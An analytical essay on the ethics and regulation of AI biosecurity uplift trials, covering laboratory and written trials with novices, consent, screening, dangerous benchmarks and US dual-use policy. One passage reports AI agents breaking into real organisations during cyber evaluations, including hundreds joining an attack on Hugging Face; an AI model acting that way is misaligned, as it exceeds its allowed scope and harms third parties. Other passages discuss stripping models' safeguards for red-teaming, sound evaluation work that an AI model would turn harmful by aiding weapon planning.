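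The Los Alamos paper mentions only the human-subjects board, although participants put recombinant DNA into bacteria. A large laboratory may already have had biosafety approval for routine procedures like this, but approval for trained staff doesn't settle whether novices should attempt them on a chatbot's advice. Future papers should state which committee reviewed the biological work and whether it knew that the participants were untrained.

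### Safe tasks and real threats

Active Site's participants produced a virus that does not cause disease and cannot replicate on its own. The organisers also kept the tasks biologically separate, so participants practised individual steps without joining them into a complete project. These precautions were sensible, but they make it harder to draw conclusions about a real attack.

A high success rate in the trial would have exaggerated the danger, because the trial was in some ways easier than an attack would be. Active Site notes that its virus is generally considered simpler to make than influenza. Someone who can complete three separate tasks may be unable to combine them. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, which the organisers had done for the participants.

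The trial was harder in other ways. Participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. Many made limited use of the AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for it to examine. A determined attacker might have more time and learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. In lessons from the trial published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, another of the trial's senior authors writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

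Measuring uplift by comparing groups with and without AI only partly corrects for a task that is too easy or too hard, even though both groups face the same task. AI could be most useful, or least reliable, for exactly the steps that the organisers removed for safety, such as combining the stages of a project. Without testing those steps, the organisers can't tell which.

The Los Alamos researchers rank safety as the most important criterion for a good task, followed by the ability to distinguish the two groups and then resemblance to a real threat. Their own task was too easy to distinguish the groups well. They suggest making such tasks harder by limiting time, leaving out some of the materials or mislabelling samples. Mislabelling could make a task less safe, because people cannot handle a substance with appropriate care if its label is wrong. It would be acceptable only if everything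 in the laboratory was harmless however it was labelled, and if participants had agreed beforehand that they might be given false information.

Easy tasks may also be informative. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. If they are right, the most worrying result of the Active Site trial might be that 55% of novices grew cells successfully without any AI.

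Researchers can also reduce the hazard by avoiding laboratory work altogether. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI systems, ran its study of novices only on computers to limit potential harm, so the study did not test manual skills.

None of these limitations would justify giving novices a dangerous pathogen. An accident could infect people who never agreed to the risk, and a participant who succeeded would have gained the ability the researchers feared. It is better to use several safe tasks that each resemble a different part of the threat, and to state which parts remain untested.

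### Trials too small to answer their question

Participants in a trial accept risks and give up their time to help produce knowledge. If the trial has too few participants to produce that knowledge, even small risks become harder to justify. If such a trial detects no effect, readers may also mistake that result for evidence that there is none.

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The Active Site researchers planned for 90% power, which would require about 75 people per group, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group completed the core tasks. Only about 6% of participants succeeded, so the power was much lower than planned. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect, rising to about 73% if AI had tripled the odds.

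The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, so doubling the odds would mean a rate of about 12% in the AI group. The trial would therefore miss a near-doubling in the success rate almost two-thirds of the time. Detecting an increase of that size with 80% power would take roughly 300 people in each group, based on the standard formula for comparing two proportions. That is about four times as many as took part.

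The organisers took reasonable care, basing their assumptions on pilot testing and expert advice. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. An IRB reviewing the plan in early 2025 would have had little reason to object, but it would have more reason to object to a similar trial now, because anyone proposing one can see how rarely novices complete the whole sequence.

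The result still influenced people's judgements. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's predictions. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates somewhat. But this convergence doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate, since people who see one another's predictions often converge even without new evidence.

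The evidence supports only a modest revision to earlier estimates of AI's effect. Forecasters had expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is still within the researchers' interval for the core tasks, as that runs up to 2.35. The trial showed more clearly that few novices complete this work in eight weeks, with or without AI. This does not establish that AI doesn't help.

The Los Alamos researchers argue that such studies should not be judged by statistical power, because people differ too much, and success is too hard to measure, for a simple test of whether uplift occurred. They would rather record in detail where people make mistakes and how they use the AI. This is a good defence of a pilot. A study with five people per group can reveal that a model repeatedly describes buttons that do not exist, and the participants' effort is not wasted if the researchers use what they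 learn to design a better study.

This defence is weaker when small studies are used to decide whether a model is safe to release, because that decision depends on how much the model helps. The Los Alamos researchers themselves do not treat small studies as sufficient. As a rough guide, they suggest calculating the minimum size of the AI group by dividing one by the probability that an attacker would give up on the AI after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the group needs at least 100 people.

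Recruiting more people can make a trial more informative, but it also exposes more people to the hazards. Organisers can also run a larger pilot to find out how often novices succeed, choose a main outcome that about half of them are likely to achieve, or plan from the start to measure partial progress, as the Active Site researchers did to a limited extent. A board should ask about these options before it approves a trial, and the consent form should not promise a clear answer if the organisers do not expect one.

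### Newer models and newer trials

The two trials tested models from mid-2025 or earlier. The Los Alamos trial used o1, and most of the Active Site trial used models available in June 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last weeks of the Active Site trial.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes SecureBio and RAND's later analysis of the Active Site conversations. It found that the 2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Inaccurate advice therefore held participants back, as well as poor manual skill. Better advice might have produced a larger effect, although novices would still have had to carry it out correctly.

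Government institutes and developers have also run laboratory studies. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* covers a December 2025 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose internal studies found that novices with access to an AI model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. The institute also found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. These findings sound more alarming than Active Site's, but the protocol result covers only written work, and the laboratory result doesn't show how many novices would have succeeded without AI. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies, including work by the institute and Anthropic, as small, short or both. No group appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

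The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The lessons METR published include a proposal to run such trials about twice a year and rely on benchmarks in between. This would work only if developers could strengthen a model's safeguards after release, and they cannot reliably do that once anyone can download the model.

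More frequent trials would give developers better evidence, but each one would expose another group of novices to laboratory hazards, and possibly to models with fewer safeguards. Before approving a repeat, a board should ask whether the researchers could answer their question from existing data. SecureBio and RAND, for example, learned a lot about newer models from the 2025 conversations. A new trial is easier to justify if it tests something old conversations cannot show, such as whether novices can act on better advice.

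## Written and computer-based trials with people

Participants in a written or computer-based trial handle no biological material, so the work is unlikely to injure them. The larger concern is what they learn. Some of these trials have asked people to plan a biological attack, and some have given them AI models that answer dangerous questions without refusing. Written and computer-based trials are appealing partly because they are convenient, since laboratory trials can take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*.

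### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect than the laboratory trials did. Scale AI and SecureBio recruited 57 novices in two groups. Ten people, mostly from the arts and social sciences, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one coding task, with or without AI. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for each. AI users could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

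After statistical adjustment, the novices were right about 5% of the time without AI and just over 17% of the time with it, or about three and a half times as often. The odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The paper describes the novices as 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but that figure is the ratio of their odds of being right.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for virologists working without AI. This comparison favors the novices because they had up to an hour and a half per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

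AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where participants scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed much of the advantage AI would have provided by finding the right literature.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. This figure is weaker than it looks because it comes from notes that participants wrote after each task, which an AI model then sorted into categories. The suggested questions for the notes did not ask directly about safeguards, so participants who had trouble might not have mentioned it. The same sorting found refusals by an AI in the notes of 25% of people who had AI and 22% of people who did not, which is odd because the second group had no AI. The scores are better evidence on this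 point, since the models still helped enough to more than triple the novices' accuracy, whatever the safeguards blocked.

### Earlier trials

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the first of these exercises, an hour in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses and gave practical advice about obtaining them. Nobody attempted the task without AI, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots added to an ordinary internet search. Soice and colleagues acknowledge that it was not a rigorous experiment.

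RAND, a research organisation, added a comparison group in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Working in teams of three, 45 researchers played attackers and spent up to 80 hours each over seven weeks writing attack plans. In the main comparison, eight teams had the internet and an AI model from summer 2023, and four had only the internet. Experts scored how workable each plan was on a scale of 1 to 9. Plans written with AI averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough for an effective attack. With so few teams, the study could detect only a difference of about one point or more, so it could have missed a modest benefit from AI.

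The largest of the trials, described in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 in addition to the internet. Everyone answered five questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. The two gains are hard to compare because the biologists given GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students given GPT-4 used the standard one.

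Anthropic's trials were smaller but had more direct consequences. Participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon, using either the internet alone or both the internet and Claude. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, each group had 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic contracted through SepalAI and Mercor. The version of Claude had its safeguards removed, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

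Participants who used Claude 4 models scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical mistakes, according to Anthropic's account, as extracted on the website AI for Less Suffering. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even so, Zhang and colleagues write that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. Perrigo's *Time* article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, also reports that the model was better than its predecessors at advising novices in internal tests.

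### Approval and consent

Of the four accounts in the table, only OpenAI's mentions an ethics board. Participants in that trial gave informed consent through the institutional review board (IRB) process of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that designed the questions.

| Trial | Ethics board and consent | Screening | Limits on what participants could learn or share |
|---|---|---|---|
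| MIT (Soice and colleagues) | None reported | People with graduate training in science sat out | None reported |
| RAND (Mouton and colleagues) | None reported | Staff of RAND and Gryphon Scientific, without security clearances | Protected computer network |
| OpenAI | Consent through Gryphon Scientific's IRB process | U.S. citizens or permanent residents who passed a criminal background check | Confidentiality agreement, unconnected tasks, supervised sessions for the biologists |
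| Scale AI and SecureBio (Zhang and colleagues) | None reported | Participants described their own backgrounds | Promise not to share the questions, automatic logging of most AI use |

The gaps in the table leave readers unable to tell whether anyone reviewed the other trials, because an organisation may have obtained approval without mentioning it. The Scale AI paper has an appendix on ethics and confidentiality, which says that the researchers told participants to keep identifying details out of their notes and had them agree not to share the questions. It reports no board approval, consent procedure or background check.

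A private company may not have needed approval, but some of the paper's authors list the University of Oxford or the University of California, Berkeley, as their affiliation. A university's policy could require review if they did the work in their university roles. Consent also deserved attention because most of the people who answered the written questions were staff, paid by the hour. Like the Los Alamos employees, they may have found it hard to refuse.

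The case for treating RAND's red-teamers as research subjects is fairly strong, because the study produced a finding about people. It compared how well they performed with and without AI, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than its access to AI. RAND could counter that the red-teamers were researchers doing their jobs.

The stated aim of the MIT class exercise was to find out whether chatbots could help non-experts cause a pandemic. That is a research question, so the exercise may have needed ethical review, even though teachers do not normally need a board's permission to set class exercises. Students may also feel unable to refuse an exercise set by their teacher. An instructor planning a similar exercise should settle beforehand whether it is research, and should offer an alternative to students who do not want to take part.

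### What participants take away

Participants can learn a lot without seeing a correct answer. They may learn which databases to search, how to break a hard problem into smaller ones and how to use an AI model more effectively. The questions can also reveal what the specialists who wrote them consider important.

How much of this people retain is unknown, and none of the accounts in the table reports retesting participants weeks later. Zhang and colleagues print a small random sample of participants' notes. One person who used AI felt they had been finding answers more than learning the principles behind them. Another, after the longest virology task, wrote that they now genuinely understood how the technique worked. Organisers could measure retention fairly safely by adding harmless questions of similar difficulty and testing participants on those a month later. Retesting them on the dangerous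 material would help them remember it.

Participants may also leave more confident than their knowledge justifies. In the Scale AI trial, AI users felt more confident than the internet-only group at every stage. When AI users said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without AI. Misplaced confidence might make an attacker waste months on a plan that cannot work. It might also persuade someone to attempt a project they would otherwise have thought too difficult, and even a failed attempt could cause an accident.

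Participants in the internet-only group also learn from the exercise. RAND's highest-scoring plan came from an extra team that had an AI model, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to diligent reading of published research. OpenAI found that its participants could locate dangerous material online more easily than it had expected. Because the assignment itself gives people a reason to spend hours looking for things they would not otherwise have looked for, it creates some of the risk, and any precautions should cover both groups.

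Most participants in these trials could do the same work at home. If a trial uses a public chatbot with its normal safeguards, a few dozen people spend an afternoon practising with a tool that millions already use, and the added danger is probably very small. The danger is harder to dismiss when the organisers supply what participants could not get elsewhere, such as a model that never refuses, training in how to use it well, or unpublished questions written by biosecurity specialists. In OpenAI's trial, the half of the biologists who had GPT-4 received all three.

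Learning can also distort the results. The ten people in the Scale AI trial who alternated between conditions may have learned facts or methods from the AI and used them later in their internet-only tasks, which would raise the internet-only scores and make AI look less useful than it was. OpenAI gave each participant the tasks in random order so that growing experience would not favour any one task.

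### Screening

Organisers screen participants for the right level of skill, so that the result applies to the attackers they have in mind, and to exclude people who are likely to misuse what they learn. Scale AI's reported screening addressed only skill and relied on what participants said about themselves. One of the printed notes, from a supposed novice, mentions past experience in a wet lab. Including such a person weakens the result, and that person is also better able to act on a written protocol.

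OpenAI used a criminal background check to screen participants for trustworthiness. The check probably did little to reduce the trial's validity, because a criminal record has no obvious bearing on how well someone uses a chatbot. But such a check can only find people who have already been caught, and it would miss someone who forms a bad intention later. It could also deny paid work to someone with an old and irrelevant conviction. Organisers can reduce that unfairness by deciding in advance which offences matter, such as violence or threats, and ignoring the rest.

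The restriction to U.S. citizens and permanent residents is harder to defend as a safety measure, though it may simplify background checks. A citizen can misuse knowledge as easily as a visitor can, and the rule excludes many students and researchers in American biology departments.

Screening should be strictest for people who could put the knowledge to use. A novice who learns part of a protocol still has to acquire the manual skills, and the laboratory trials suggest that few novices do so quickly. A working biologist may already have the skills, the equipment and a plausible reason to order materials. OpenAI was right to add security for its biologists, some of whom also had access to the less restricted model. A company that recruits through a contractor, as Anthropic did, should find out what checks the contractor makes before giving anyone access to a model without safeguards.

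### Confidentiality, split tasks and supervision

A confidentiality agreement discourages participants from passing on what they saw and keeps the questions usable for later tests. It will not stop a participant who intends to kill people. It can also do harm if participants believe it forbids them from telling a doctor that the work upset them or telling a regulator that the organisers were careless. The agreement should state that they may do both.

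Splitting the work into separate tasks is a stronger protection. OpenAI based each of its five tasks on a different process and biological agent, so nobody could join a participant's answers into instructions for any one weapon. But such a trial can't show whether AI helps people combine the parts. In the RAND study, one team with AI got around its hardest biological problem by changing its overall plan, and researchers would have missed that decision if they had asked separate questions. Mouton and colleagues also used a scoring formula that penalised plans strong in biology but weak in operations, or the reverse, because an attack needs both.

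RAND and Anthropic accepted more risk by asking participants for complete plans, and Anthropic did so with safeguards removed. A company might reasonably make that choice when deciding how tightly to protect a new model, but it should first try splitting the task into separate questions. If participants with AI do no better on those questions than participants without it, a complete plan may still be worth testing, but with a smaller and more carefully vetted group.

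Organisers can also withhold the correct answers from participants. The researchers who collected data for the Scale AI trial could not have revealed most of them, because their colleagues kept the answer keys from them to prevent bias. Participants in many studies can expect an explanation afterwards, but here they would leave without learning which of their beliefs were false. This hardly matters for most novices, but a biologist who picked up a mistaken idea about containment could take it back to her own laboratory, so organisers should correct errors about safety even if they correct nothing else. Organisers can state in the consent form that participants will not receive their results, which is honest and does not weaken the trial.

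Being honest with participants would distort the results more in a trial of deliberately false answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading replies might deter misuse better than refusals, because people recognise a refusal and look elsewhere. To test this on people, researchers would have to mislead them. If the consent form warned of false answers, participants would check everything more carefully than an unsuspecting attacker, and the trial would underestimate how well the method works. Without that warning, participants would not have agreed to what happened. The least bad compromise seems to be to warn participants generally that some information may be wrong, and to explain fully afterwards which safety-relevant answers were false.

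Supervised devices keep the model and the material under the organisers' control. The biologists in OpenAI's study worked at a secure site without their phones while a proctor watched their screens, and they lost access to the special model when the experiment ended. These arrangements limited sessions to five hours. Only two of the 100 participants ran out of time, so the limit probably had little effect on the results for tasks of this length, though a real attacker could take months. For security, OpenAI also turned off GPT-4's browsing and data-analysis tools, which it acknowledges might have made the model considerably more useful. RAND's seven-week study on a protected network shows that security does not always require short sessions, but nobody can supervise what participants remember or discuss between sessions.

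### How many people to expose

OpenAI deliberately kept its trial small, because each repetition would expose a new group to information about biological threats and other developers were likely to run similar trials. As a result, the trial could detect only very large effects. This is a poor trade-off if the answer remains unclear and the company has to repeat the trial with another 100 people. A single trial with 300 participants might expose fewer people than a series of inconclusive ones.

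Scale AI used ten participants for its written questions and had each of them answer many. Together they gave nearly 400 answers, judging by the numbers of questions and of participants per question in the paper. This meant that fewer people saw the material, but each saw far more of it, and ten people are a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general. Where the questions are dangerous mainly in combination, spreading them over more participants would be safer.

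The Scale AI results also suggest that some tests may not need human participants. AI models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. A developer can test whether a model has dangerous knowledge without exposing participants to it, but needs a human trial to learn how much of that knowledge people manage to use.

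### Consent to knowledge

Participants who leave an uplift trial early can ask the organisers to delete their data, but they cannot unlearn the material. The consent form should therefore describe the subject matter before they see any of it, including whether they will have to imagine killing large numbers of people. It should also explain who will keep the logs.

Explaining the danger fully to participants can itself reveal sensitive information. OpenAI's training covered the seven experimental effects that U.S. policy on dual-use research singled out at the time. The policy was public, so the training revealed little. But a consent form can safely include only so much detail, and participants can decide whether to take part without knowing which questions the organisers consider most hazardous.

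### Whether such a trial is "benign"

The federal exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" requires an activity to be brief and harmless, among other conditions. RAND's seven-week study and the two months of written questions at Scale AI would be hard to call brief. A session like OpenAI's, which took most people about three hours, could qualify, unless the activity must also be harmless to people outside the trial.

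The regulation's wording suggests that only harm to participants counts, but the exemption's likely purpose suggests that harm to others should count too. An exemption makes sense for studies with so little at stake that full review would waste a board's time, and more is at stake in a trial that asks people to plan an attack with an unrestricted model.

This dispute matters less than one might expect, because a board that reviewed the trial in full would look more closely at consent and recruitment but could still leave later misuse out of its assessment.

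The exemption is defensible for a short trial that uses a public model and unconnected questions, because participants could do much the same at home. An institution should not rely on the exemption for a trial that uses a model that doesn't refuse, or one in which participants must produce a complete plan, even if a lawyer would allow it.

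## Tests with no research participants

Evaluators run benchmarks, red-teaming exercises and automated agent tasks far more often than trials with people. They also test biological design models, which learn from data such as DNA and protein sequences and can propose new sequences. These tests usually have no research participants, but they can still endanger the public. A test may produce a guide that attackers could use, a model without safeguards or a hazardous biological design, and most of the rules that might address these dangers apply only once someone handles biological material.

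### Why an IRB usually has no role

An IRB protects the people whom researchers study, but in these tests the researchers study a model. The specialists who write benchmark questions, grade answers or probe the model don't normally count as human subjects, because they work on the test and are not themselves being studied. An IRB would therefore probably decide that a proposal for a question set did not need its review, even if the questions were very dangerous.

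Even interviews with experts can fall outside the rule. For *Virologist Opinions*, Walsh and Gronvall (2025) interviewed 21 people, nearly all academic virologists, about the risks of AI and how to govern it. The IRB office at their school of public health determined that this was not human-subjects research, presumably because the questions were about AI and policy. Another office might have disagreed, since the findings are about what virologists think.

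A team that gets such a decision should not present it as ethical approval. The office has decided only whether the work is research on people, and nobody has yet considered whether the test is dangerous.

### Question sets, records and modified models

A benchmark of dangerous capabilities is a list of problems that specialists think an attacker would have to solve, often with the answers. BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, a guide for people on its training courses, warns that a benchmark's code or data could help malicious actors identify which AI models are most useful to them. This could happen even if every question came from published science. Someone who knows little biology cannot easily tell a good answer from a plausible wrong one, but with an answer key he could compare ten chatbots and choose the best.

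Red-team records carry a similar risk because they show which requests the model refused and contain its answers to the rest. The developer needs enough detail to fix the problem, but few of its staff need every transcript.

Pannu and colleagues recommend testing for general capabilities without including particular pathogens in the design. Their main reason is that lists of pathogens go out of date and make people less watchful for new threats. General questions may also be less useful to an attacker, who would have to adapt the answers to a particular organism. However, a general method can serve more than one purpose, so leaving out a pathogen's name does not make a question safe.

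Evaluators may also remove a model's safeguards, or train it further on biological data, to estimate what a determined attacker could achieve. If this works, the resulting model is more dangerous than the original. Anyone who stole a copy of its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, could keep using it indefinitely.

This problem is hardest to avoid when the safeguard is a gap in the model's knowledge. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left some worrying data out of its training. An evaluator might want to know whether an outsider could restore the missing ability by training the model on that data. The most direct test is to do this, but success would produce the model that the developers chose not to make. Evaluators who go ahead should keep the weights on isolated computers, let very few people copy them, and delete them once someone has checked the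 results.

### Designs, laboratories and agents

An expert can usually grade a chatbot's answer by reading it. But a biological design model may produce a genetic sequence, and reading the sequence may not reveal whether it would work. Scientists have shown that AI models can design entirely new viruses, according to RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Those viruses infect bacteria, not people. A test that asked for a comparable virus that infects people would create a hazardous file even if nobody built the virus.

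Pannu and colleagues point out that researchers currently have to make a new sequence and test it in a laboratory to find out whether it works. If a dangerous design works, the laboratory then holds the hazard that researchers ran the test to warn about.

Accidents happen even in good laboratories. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (Zhang, 2026) cites a review that documented dozens of laboratory infections and escapes of pathogens between 2000 and 2021. In 2003 and 2004, laboratory workers in Singapore and Taiwan caught SARS at work. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union killed at least 68 people. These accidents did not necessarily involve modified pathogens, and one modified to spread more easily could do far more damage.

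Scientific standards of proof still push evaluators towards laboratory work. Walsh and Gronvall asked virologists what evidence would convince them that an AI model could design a novel pathogen. Most wanted laboratory data, and none suggested that computer results alone would be enough. This standard is sensible for a scientific claim, but a safety test could meet it literally only by creating a novel pathogen. A developer can reasonably restrict a model on weaker evidence, because an unnecessary restriction is usually much easier to reverse than an outbreak.

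The U.S. government has asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, in which a harmless design stands in for a dangerous one. For example, a model might redesign a harmless protein to tolerate heat, and a laboratory could check the result at little risk. Success would show that the model can improve a protein in a chosen way. It would be weaker evidence that the model could improve a pathogen, which depends on many traits working together.

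Another danger is that automated agents may act outside the test. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI models had broken into real organisations during cyber evaluations. METR's investigation that August found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

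A biology task given to an AI agent could cause physical harm if the agent could order DNA or run experiments in a cloud lab, an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely. The test's organisers can give the agent imitation versions of these services that record its requests without carrying them out. If the test needs real equipment, a person who understands the biology should approve every order and every run.

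### The case against building evaluations

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has argued that the government should begin assessing the risks of specialised biological tools by drawing on the scientific literature and expert judgement rather than by building evaluations. Smith, Rose and colleagues make this argument in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, but they do not extend it to general-purpose chatbots, for which they call evaluations important.

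Part of their case is the practical point that biological tools differ so much that a test for one may be useless for another. For instance, a test of whether a protein-design tool can produce new toxins cannot be applied to a tool that assembles genomes. Each test also needs staff who can use the tool being tested well.

Choosing which tools to test is also difficult. Universities and companies of many kinds build leading tools, and some of these tools need little computing power to train. Smith and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about 3 × 10²¹ computing operations to train. A 2023 U.S. executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ operations. AlphaFold 2 used about 3% of that amount, so a similar threshold would miss many capable tools.

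It is also unclear which step in making a weapon is hardest, and therefore which tools matter most. A group with few resources might gain most from a tool that makes a known pathogen easier to build, while a well-funded one might gain more from a tool that designs new agents.

Smith and colleagues also raise a safety concern. An evaluation may require someone to complete a task that a weapon-maker would also have to complete, and the finished test then contains information on how to do it. They doubt that this risk and the expense are justified where the literature and experts already provide enough information for a decision.

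They do not rule out evaluations. They would first assess the risks of many categories of tool and consider red teaming only for high-risk categories where important questions remained. If the red team obtained harmful information from a tool, evaluators could then build an automated test to check whether later tools provide it too.

Pannu and colleagues argue for building evaluations, which makes their paper a useful reply to Smith and colleagues, although it does not address them directly. They want measures precise enough to restrict the most worrying models without impeding the rest, which requires knowing what each model can do. They describe accurate measurement as "value-neutral", since a finding that most biological models cannot do anything dangerous would also be very informative. Set questions and tasks can also be standardised, whereas assessments that rely heavily on human judgement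 may vary between assessors.

Evaluators can sometimes run such tests without writing new dangerous material. The biosecurity evaluation of Evo 2 reused ProteinGym, a computer benchmark of how well models predict the effects of changes to proteins. Pannu and colleagues propose a secure system through which developers and governments could share tests that must stay secret.

Two of the paper's authors had signed a public commitment to evaluate such models before release, so they were not neutral about whether evaluation is worthwhile. SecureBio, which also builds these tests, has a similar interest. It holds that missing a real danger is far worse than raising a false alarm. This is still a serious answer to Smith and colleagues, because a literature review cannot reveal an ability that nobody has looked for.

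The disagreement depends largely on how much experts can judge without a test. The virologists' interviews suggest some caution. Most of the interviewees, who spoke between May and July 2024, were unfamiliar with red teaming and similar methods. They especially doubted that general-purpose models could help novices write detailed experimental plans. By 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that AI greatly helped non-experts with written protocols. The virologists' view may have been reasonable at the time, and many expected to change their minds, but a government that relied on it a year later would have underestimated the models.

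A literature review can also be hazardous. A report that ranked tools by how much each helps with a particular step in making a weapon would be useful to an attacker, and BlueDot warns that detailed attack scenarios can serve as instruction manuals if they leak.

For specialised biological tools, it is better to start with a review of published research, as Smith and colleagues propose. A review costs less than a new test, can cover many tools, and usually creates a smaller amount of dangerous material. A review is not enough by itself for general-purpose models, because companies replace them every few months and published research goes out of date too quickly. In both cases, anyone who wants to write a new set of hazardous questions should be able to name a decision that cannot be made with existing evidence.

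### Biosafety review

An institutional biosafety committee may have a role if someone tests a computer-generated design in a laboratory. But the NIH Guidelines, which require the committee's review, do not bind a company that has no NIH funding and makes the design in its own laboratory.

Local law may require it anyway. Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Active Site is based, has regulated recombinant DNA work by ordinance since 1977, and its rules apply to private companies as well as universities. Most places have no such ordinance, so companies doing identical experiments in different places may face different requirements.

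The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* also notes that the federal government regulates "select agents", listed pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health. These rules apply to private laboratories as well as federally funded ones. However, they might not cover a design that matches nothing on the list, and new designs are what the evaluator of a biological design model wants to examine.

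NIH's draft biosafety policy would add natural pathogens to what a committee reviews, but it could also remove some low-risk experiments. The draft covers only laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health, according to an NIH summary (2026), so a committee might no longer review a test in which a robot only assembles harmless DNA. The policy would still apply only to institutions with NIH support.

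Biosafety reporting can also conflict with secrecy. Institutions must currently report significant accidents to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. Members of the public can obtain these reports under freedom-of-information law. An evaluator who plans to keep a design secret should agree with the committee beforehand on how to report an accident fully without including the sequence. Secrecy would not justify leaving out anything a doctor needed to treat an exposed worker.

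### Dual-use rules and computational work

U.S. dual-use rules developed around physical experiments. In 2025 the National Academies held a workshop on publishing computational biology research because existing policies gave researchers little help in judging its risks.

The government had begun to address computational work in its 2024 policy on dual-use research. Walsh and Gronvall explain that the policy encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee work that could produce AI models for designing dangerous agents. This advice might have covered an evaluator who retrained a biological model to see how dangerous it could become, but almost certainly not someone who wrote questions for a chatbot.

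The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, Executive Order 14292 called for the government to revise or replace it within 120 days, by early September. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* complained that the deadline had passed without a new policy. The government issued the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Zhang's review, updated to 28 July, incorrectly describes it as still under development.

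Agencies have until mid-November 2026 to give institutions guidance on following the new policy. The order's suspension of federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function stays in force until they do and the new review bodies exist. For now, an evaluator cannot use federal money to make an AI-generated design in the laboratory if the result might be a more dangerous pathogen.

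The U.S. Government's new policy generally permits researchers to design biological agents on a computer, but it applies once they propose to create one that could be dangerous in the ways the policy lists. This gives evaluators a clear place to stop, but the policy does not address the information hazard of the design itself. A federally funded team could generate a design for a virus that it would not be allowed to make, and the policy would not require anyone to review how the team stored the file.

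The policy's exception for foreign "entities of concern" could affect joint computational tests by American and Chinese evaluators if the tests were federally funded and counted as life-sciences research, and if the government's list covered the Chinese partner. The list is due by mid-November. The restriction may protect sensitive material, but it could also prevent evaluators from agreeing on common tests for a danger both countries face.

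Suppose an AI company pays a university to build some of its new model's designs and test whether they work. If the university receives federal money for life-sciences research, it must check even privately funded projects against the policy's definitions. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, a legal summary, lists this monitoring among the new duties. The university must also report any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work to its main federal funder once a year, so an experiment may be over before it is reported.

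If the company instead uses a private laboratory without federal funding, the precautions are voluntary. Ignoring them could make the laboratory ineligible for future federal funding or contracts, but that penalty matters mainly to businesses that want government work.

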